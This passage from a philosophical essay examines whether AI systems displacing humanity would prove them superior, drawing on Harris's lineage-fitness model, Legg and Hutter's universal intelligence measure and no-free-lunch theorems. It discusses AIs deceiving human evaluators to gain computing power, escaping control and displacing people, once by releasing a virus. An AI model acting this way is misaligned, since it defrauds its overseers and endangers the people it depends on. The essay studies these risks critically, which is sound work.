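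A program's long-run success in this model depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the total quantity of a program's descendants after s generations, the lineage exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s increases. This equals the geometric mean, across generations, of the descendants' average fitness. The same kind of average determines which plants do best over a mix of good and bad years, but here the descendants may be quite different from the founder.

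Suppose one program has a fitness of 4 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.1, while a rival has a fitness of 1 but designs descendants with a fitness of 1.5. After five generations the first line is still ahead, by 5.9 to 5.1. After six it is behind, and after 20 the rival's line makes up about 99 per cent of the two. The rival's line overtakes because its lineage exponent is 1.5 and the first line's is 1.1, so anyone who judged the programs by their own performance would have predicted the wrong winner.

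A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's line. When every program has an exponent, any line whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a long time first.

Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, and fitness can fall steadily until it approaches zero. The basic assumptions allow an intelligent system to design a worse one, and Harris notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards later success. Even if we also assume that every program has at least a 10 per cent chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, the model guarantees only that long-run growth per generation will be at least a tenth of the highest fitness any program can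 reach.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy of itself, roughly, a copy whose descendants are all just like it. Someone who thinks survivors are superior could reasonably cite this result, because it describes a kind of evolution in which the eventual winners are the fittest the process could have produced.

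But fitness in the model is the computing power that people hand out, and people can be wrong about what deserves it. Suppose evaluators score each AI on how useful it seems. One system is worth 6 and scores 6, while another is worth 5 but scores 8 because it misleads the evaluators. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness, evolution selects for deception as well as real ability. He suggests basing reproduction on performance in well-defined computational tasks, where there is no human judge to fool. He also warns that if human benefit is only correlated with fitness, and there is no limit to how bad things can get, catastrophes can occur even at maximum fitness.

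The model leaves out a lot, including communication between AIs and the possibility that they adapt their designs to how people behave. Systems that did either might escape the control the model assumes. The model can't predict what real AI systems will do, but it shows that the winner need not be better, even among systems intelligent enough to design their own offspring.

### What an AI's victory would show

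If AI systems did displace humanity, they would have been fitter than people in a particular environment at a particular time. People would have built most of that environment, including chip factories, power stations, and laws and markets designed for human purposes. Until an AI could maintain the electricity grid itself, it would be thriving on something people provide, as a grey squirrel does when it feeds at a bird table.

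Whether winning showed superiority would also depend on how the AI won. If it released a virus that killed people, it would have won partly because the virus couldn't infect it. Squirrelpox similarly helps grey squirrels displace reds, because it kills reds but rarely harms greys, and nobody thinks immunity to a virus makes an animal better in general. If people had fewer children and left the world to machines, as Shiller recommends, the machines would survive mainly because people had chosen that outcome.

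Victory in a market would be stronger evidence of superiority. Ball's imaginary company competes with human rivals under the same laws and for the same customers, and its AI systems do the work better. Those systems are competitively superior in the strict sense, and it would be a mistake to deny this because the result is unwelcome. But this superiority would be limited to the tasks that market paid for.

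Ball suggests that the market could come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. An AI that had succeeded by pleasing human customers would then face an environment without them, partly as a result of its own success. Its earlier victory over people would not show whether it would do well there or end up like the cheating bacteria that eliminated the cells they depended on. That would depend largely on how general an advantage its intelligence turned out to be.

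### What a bridge premise would have to add

By the standards of the most serious successionists, winning can't be what makes a successor better. Two AI systems could displace humanity in exactly the same way, even if one had rich and happy experiences and the other had none. Faggella would think that the first might be a worthy successor and the second a disaster, and Shiller's argument would support only the first.

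Moore and Huxley had already separated "fittest" from "best", and the distinction applies to machines as well as to organisms. An AI's victory would be evidence of its moral superiority only if winners tend to have whatever makes a being valuable. Nobody has shown this for consciousness, since we do not know whether an AI that felt something would win more computing power than one that did the same work and felt nothing. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfishness, and in Harris's model it favours deception wherever deception gives an advantage. Boudry and Friederich give some reason for hope, because breeders who wanted honest and gentle systems might get them. But then the breeders' choices would explain those traits, and we could examine the systems directly instead of inferring their character from their success.

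For AI systems to be superior to us, it would also have to be possible to have a higher moral status than humans. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that most philosophers think nothing matters more than a human being, which some express by saying humans have "full" moral status. He asks whether some entity might nevertheless have more. If none could, AI successors might still have better lives than ours or be more numerous, but no single AI would count for more than a single person.

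Even if AIs mattered more than humans, a successionist would still have to explain why they may replace us. Most people think a human matters more than a dog, but few think this alone would justify killing all the dogs and using their food to raise more people. The explanation requires a premise about when a more valuable being may displace a less valuable one, and that premise is harder to defend than the claim that AIs matter more.

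The same gap appears in the weaker proposal that AI should govern humans rather than replace them. Critics have accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of wanting this, and Mowshowitz quotes his denial. Amodei compares government by AI with autocracy. He says that even if autocrats made better and faster decisions than democracies, as people have claimed since ancient times, that would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. If he is right, an AI system could make better decisions than we do and still have no right to govern us.

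### Humanity's own dominance

These objections also rule out an argument people sometimes use to defend humanity, that we are superior because we outlasted the Neanderthals, spread to every continent and now decide the fate of most large animals. This success shows how fit we have been in the environments of the last few tens of thousands of years, and increasingly in environments we have altered to suit ourselves. It does not show that we would do well in other environments, or that we have more moral worth than the animals we displaced. As Gould argued about native plants, incumbents may simply have arrived first and done well enough.

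Sutton has a point when he tells Patel that people should avoid feeling that things should always go well for us because "we are here first". Being first is no more a sign of superiority than being last. But people don't need to be superior to have a claim to go on living, just as a tenant can object to eviction without proving that nobody else would make better use of the flat.

The Vox article offers a different defence, arguing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". This explains why people may reasonably care about humanity without first checking how it ranks in the universe. But it can't show that humanity is objectively better, and an AI that could value its own existence could make the same argument about itself.

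### Why successionism spreads, and what its critics must avoid

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that people who build AI while believing it could end humanity are under severe mental strain, which grows the closer they are to the work. They are drawn to any story in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story, since it turns the feared outcome into the goal. Others are that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

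Kulveit applies selection to ideas. He argues that successionism is well adapted to the social world of AI developers, and that its success there isn't evidence that it is true. This is a good reply to anyone impressed by how many clever people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false, because people can come to believe true things for comforting reasons. The same kind of explanation also applies to humanists, since humans have an obvious motive for believing that humans should stay in charge.

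*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, argues against choosing a measurable quantity, such as entropy, complexity or a formal definition of intelligence, and treating whatever maximises it as the best future. This is a strong objection to Verdon's kind of successionism. A commenter who agreed pointed out that a uniform cloud of gas could score highest on some such measures, which would be a reason to distrust them.

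But the commenter also thought the objection doesn't apply to some forms of successionism. Somebody might want to replace every human with a copy of one admired AI model without wanting to maximise anything. The commenter called this preference crazy for present models, partly because such a population couldn't sustain itself, but could imagine people one day finding an AI compassionate and intelligent enough to make the replacement tempting. Shiller's argument also avoids the objection, at least in part, because it compares how well lives go, although it does add up welfare across lives.

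Another reply to the essay is that defending incumbents can also be a case of "might makes right". Humans control the planet because earlier humans took it, often from other animals and sometimes from other humans. If our only reason for keeping AI systems subordinate is that we have the power to do so, we are relying on a principle we would reject if a victorious AI used it against us. This reply would be strongest if AI systems turned out to be conscious and have interests of their own, because we would then be deciding their fate as well as ours.

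The argument that winning shows superiority has much less force against people who defend humanity on other grounds. Those alive today have plans and attachments that extinction would destroy, and they have not agreed to let anyone else rule them. These reasons would be just as good if humans were weak, and they would also count against our killing or conquering conscious AI systems. They support a strong claim against being killed or conquered, but they don't settle whether people could rightly choose, over many generations, to have nonhuman successors.

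## Would general intelligence make a successor superior in every environment?

Someone who believes that survivors are superior can argue that general intelligence undermines the idea that fitness is relative. Most adaptations suit particular surroundings, but intelligence lets its owner adapt to almost any surroundings, or change them. A polar bear, with its thick fur and layer of fat, would soon die in the Sahara. People live in both the Arctic and the Sahara with much the same bodies, because they can sew fur coats and dig wells. By the same reasoning, an AI far more intelligent than people might be fitter than people nearly everywhere, and its victory would not be due to a lucky fit to one set of conditions.

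### How people came to live almost everywhere

Our species evolved in Africa about 300,000 years ago. Before anyone farmed, people had spread into deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, and reached Australia and the Americas. Sailors later settled the remote islands of the Pacific, and people now work all year at the South Pole and in orbit. No other large mammal has spread so widely without human help.

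This spread is much better evidence of general robustness than the rabbit's success, since nobody carried the first humans to these places. The habitats differ in climate, food and disease, and most were new to the people who first entered them. The spread was also too fast for genetic change to explain most of it. A population needs many generations to evolve thick fur, but a person can make a coat in days and teach others how.

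Intelligence alone doesn't explain how people survive in harsh environments, however. Many Tibetans carry a gene variant, spread by natural selection, that helps them live in thin air. Much of what people know about a place also took generations to accumulate, and a clever newcomer can die without it. In 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha but knew much less about living there. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they probably prepared it wrongly, which would have left them short of vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

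Organisms can live in many habitats without intelligence. Bacteria thrive in hot springs, polar ice and rock far below the ground. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion article, points out that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved. Some still live much as they did before, and others moved into the guts of animals, so the arrival of more intelligent organisms gave bacteria new places to live.

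### A score for general intelligence

Testing whether one mind is more generally capable than another requires a way to combine each one's results from many environments. AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they examined more than 70 existing definitions of intelligence and condensed the common elements into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to general robustness, except that it concerns achieving goals rather than surviving.

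In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

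An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ (upsilon) | The universal intelligence score |
| π | The agent: any rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far |
| μ | One environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
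| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of environment μ, which halves with each extra bit |
| Σ | The sum over all the environments |

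An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long gets a weight of 1/8, and a 5-bit one gets 1/32. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

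On this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low, as we would hope, because it could only play chess. An agent that kept a table of which actions had led to rewards after which observations would score higher, since it could exploit simple patterns in many environments. An ideal agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the best expected result. No program can carry out this calculation, so no real machine can be AIXI. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

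Universal intelligence differs from fitness in two ways that matter here. First, the score adds up results from separate environments, so an agent that gets nothing in one can make up for it in the others. A lineage that meets the same environments one after another dies out if it leaves no offspring in one of them, which is why biologists use geometric mean fitness for changing conditions. Second, the score ignores the energy and other resources that thinking uses. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an animal that can't find that much food would be better off with a smaller brain. Wang's definition, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, fits living things better because it requires a system to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

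### No agent wins everywhere

Taken literally, the claim that an intelligent successor would be superior in every environment is false. Legg and Hutter themselves give a counterexample. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the answer is yes and keeps it if the answer is no. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But in the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by saying no.

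Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the same thing can happen to any agent. If two agents behave differently, there is some situation in which they make different choices. An environment can lead up to that situation and then give full reward forever for one choice and nothing for the other, and either agent's choice can be the one rewarded. So although plant C beat its rivals in both the meadow and the mountain garden, no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some.

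This proof shouldn't much worry a sensible defender of intelligence. Few people expect to meet the man with the gun, and patients choose doctors on the assumption that knowledge helps. The defender can still claim that intelligence gives a large advantage on average, and universal intelligence seems to provide the right average.

### Who chooses the weights?

That average depends on the reference machine. Computer languages differ in what they can express briefly, so an environment with a short program on one machine may need a longer one on another. Suppose agent P can expect a reward of 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in a second, while agent Q can expect 0.5 and 1.0. If the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, P scores about 0.119 and Q about 0.094. On a machine where those lengths are reversed, Q scores about 0.141 and P about 0.053. The agents are the same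 in both cases, just as plants A and B stayed the same when more of their seeds fell on the mountain.

Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can change the ranking. They pointed out that the change has a limit, because one machine can run another's programs using a translation program of fixed length. But a translation program of only 10 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

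Leike and Hutter showed that this expectation can fail badly if the choice of reference machine is unrestricted. They imagined an environment in which a particular agent's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, the agent scores no more than 0.001, even if it is AIXI, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also showed that some reference machine makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy possible, by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something and then never rewards it again. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

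Their critics could say that these machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider them unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from a machine we already trust, but then we have to choose the trusted machine. This test may not exclude the rigged machines either. Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine rigged to bring a favoured policy within a thousandth of the top score needs at most about 10 extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, likewise found that the measure can't be unbiased without some constraint on the machine.

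Later work has made explicit that measures of general intelligence depend on how environments are weighted. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of intelligence measures, one for each way of assigning non-negative weights to environments, and describes Legg and Hutter's as the best known. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across a wide range of environments but rejects basing the measure on a preference for simple ones.

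That rejection seems right for a question about survival. An environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does has a very short program, while a rainforest would need an enormously long one. A successor would have to live in places like the rainforest, the ocean floor or the surface of Mars. Which environments it is likely to meet depends on facts about the world, not on the choice of computer language. Doing nothing is sometimes the best policy in the real world too, as it is for a dormant seed in a drought year.

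### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Some critics go further and argue that general intelligence is impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any advantage a search method has on one class of problems is offset by worse results on another.

Suppose a forager is looking for berries on three bushes in a row. Each bush may or may not have berries, so there are eight possible arrangements. The forager checks the first bush and has time for one more. A sensible rule is to try the middle bush if the first had berries and the far bush if it didn't. The opposite rule is to try the far bush if the first had berries and the middle bush if it didn't. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, each rule finds berries at the second bush visited in four of them, because what the forager finds at the first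 bush doesn't help predict what is on the others.

But berries tend to grow in patches. Suppose we remove the two arrangements in which the middle bush differs from both its neighbours. The sensible rule now succeeds in four cases out of six, and the opposite rule in only two. The theorem still holds for all eight arrangements, but it doesn't apply to the six this forager might encounter.

The theorems therefore show that no method has an advantage if every possible arrangement of the world is equally likely, but our world isn't like that. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) compares real datasets with the data the theorems assume. Almost all possible datasets are too irregular to compress much, while real ones compress very well. Compression works by finding regularities, which a learner can also use to predict what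 comes next. The paper also finds that modern neural networks have a built-in preference for simple patterns, which suits them to real data.

Legg and Hutter had already replied that the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to universal intelligence, since it does not weight all environments equally. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter supported this in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), arguing that some methods do better than others on average if simpler problems are more likely. Lattimore and Hutter argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that a single preference for simplicity could let an algorithm succeed "in all interesting problem domains". But Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of universal intelligence limited to finite machines, so the reply depends on how we define the measure.

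Defenders of general intelligence are right that, in a world with regularities, an ability to find them can be useful in a very wide range of environments. The theorems don't rule out a general advantage, but that doesn't establish how large the advantage is, who has it, or whether a mind that is excellent at finding patterns will find the ones it needs in time to survive.

### Ants 2.0

One opponent of successionism imagines an improved ant, Ants 2.0, with an ordinary ant's body and roughly the intelligence of a pigeon, but without an ordinary ant's instincts to dig nests, lay scent trails to food, sting predators or look after its brood. If Ants 2.0 replaced all the ordinary ants, the new ants would soon die out too, leaving no ants at all, because a pigeon's intelligence isn't enough to work out that a colony needs these things.

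An AI that displaced humanity might be in the same position. Humans have inherited traits that kept their ancestors alive, and nobody has a complete list of them. One guess is that an AI might lack the right degree of stability between generations. An AI too cautious about changing itself could stagnate, and one too eager could gradually lose its good qualities. Destroying humanity might also be easier than running a lasting civilisation, since people have had for decades the weapons to destroy themselves.

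The weakness of the example is that a pigeon isn't very intelligent. If the new ants had the mind of an entomologist, they would know on the first day that they need a nest, a trail and a nursery. So the thought experiment shows that an increase in intelligence can fail to make up for lost instincts, but not that every increase must fail.

How much intelligence would be enough depends on how many vital habits are missing and how quickly the lack of each would be fatal. If the ants lack four vital habits and have an even chance of discovering each in time, their chance of discovering all four is about 6 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it is about 96 per cent. But if they lack twenty, a 99 per cent chance for each still leaves an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one. These figures assume that the discoveries are independent, which understates the chances of an entomologist,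 who would learn several of the habits from the same textbook.

An AI would have textbooks too, because people have written a great deal about how to grow food, run power stations and govern cities. It could also observe people until it displaced them. The thought experiment removes all the ordinary ants at once, but Scientific American predicts that AI will develop in small steps and become part of human companies and institutions before anything like a civilisation of robots exists. Small steps would give an AI time to discover what it lacks. They could also hide what it lacks, because it would not need to learn tasks that people were still doing for it.

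Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals, but a lineage lasts only if some of its members' goals happen to keep it going. Ordinary ants feed their larvae without understanding why. An ant with an entomologist's mind would know that the larvae will die if nobody feeds them, but knowing this might not motivate it to feed them.

### What today's AI systems need from their surroundings

Current AI systems depend heavily on what people put around them, including the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. For example, a model might solve 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with a basic harness, but 95 per cent with one that stores its earlier attempts and supplies them when relevant.

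This hypothetical model does far better in one software environment, or harness, than in the other. Neither score measures its ability independently of the harness, so a comparison with a rival model would have to state which harness each one used. The test also measures performance on puzzles, not survival. A model continues to exist as long as its developer keeps a copy, regardless of how many puzzles it solves.

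*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper on training AI agents, explains why the environment matters even for a very general learner. Every real agent trains on a limited family of environments that its developers choose, so it may lack training for the one where people use it.

An AI system's physical needs are harder to meet than its need for good software. It runs on chips in data centres, which need steady electricity and usually water or other cooling. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, which rely on printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and on materials from many countries. People mine those materials, maintain the power lines and replace the parts that fail. If every human vanished, some data centres might keep running for a while, but power failures would probably shut most of them down long before their hardware wore out.

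Dependence alone doesn't make an organism inferior. People need plants for food and oxygen, but we aren't considered inferior for that. But an AI that displaced humanity today would remove the species that keeps it running, as the cheating bacteria removed the cells they exploited. AI-controlled robots may one day take over this work, which would remove much of the problem. They would have to do more than repair individual machines, though. They would also have to maintain the mines, factories and power stations needed to make replacement parts for everything, including themselves.

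### How far the advantage could reach

An AI that could do all this might be more robust than humans in a very wide range of conditions. As Scientific American notes, machines don't need oxygen or organic food, and they might mine the outer planets. An AI could also copy what it had learned to other machines, so that all of them learned from one disaster, whereas Burke and Wills died near people who knew how to prepare the food they were eating. If such an AI did well on the sea floor, in deserts and on Mars, it would be unreasonable to insist that it was fitter only in a particular environment.

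General intelligence would still have limits. It is most useful when an agent has time to learn and can act on what it learns, and a sudden enough disaster allows neither. For example, a severe solar storm could black out power grids across continents, and farmers who had never used electricity might cope better than an AI that ran on it. An AI could prepare for solar storms, because astronomers know about them, but not for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Its most dangerous rivals would probably be other AIs. Each improvement in one AI would make the environment harsher for the others, as faster cheetahs do for gazelles, so rising intelligence might not make any particular AI safer.

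If none of these limits applied, and some AI outdid humans at every task and in every place either could realistically reach, that would establish its general robustness but not its moral worth. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* sets consciousness and emotion aside unless they affect performance. Its measure would give the same score to a thinking being and to a gigantic table listing the right response to every situation, if the two always acted alike. The score therefore does not measure whether anyone is enjoying or suffering the life in question.

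The measure also doesn't distinguish between good and bad achievements. A reward is a number that the environment sends, so an environment that rewards curing a disease carries the same weight as one that rewards spreading it, if their shortest programs are equally long. An agent with a near-perfect score would be extremely good at both, but we couldn't infer from the score which it was going to do.
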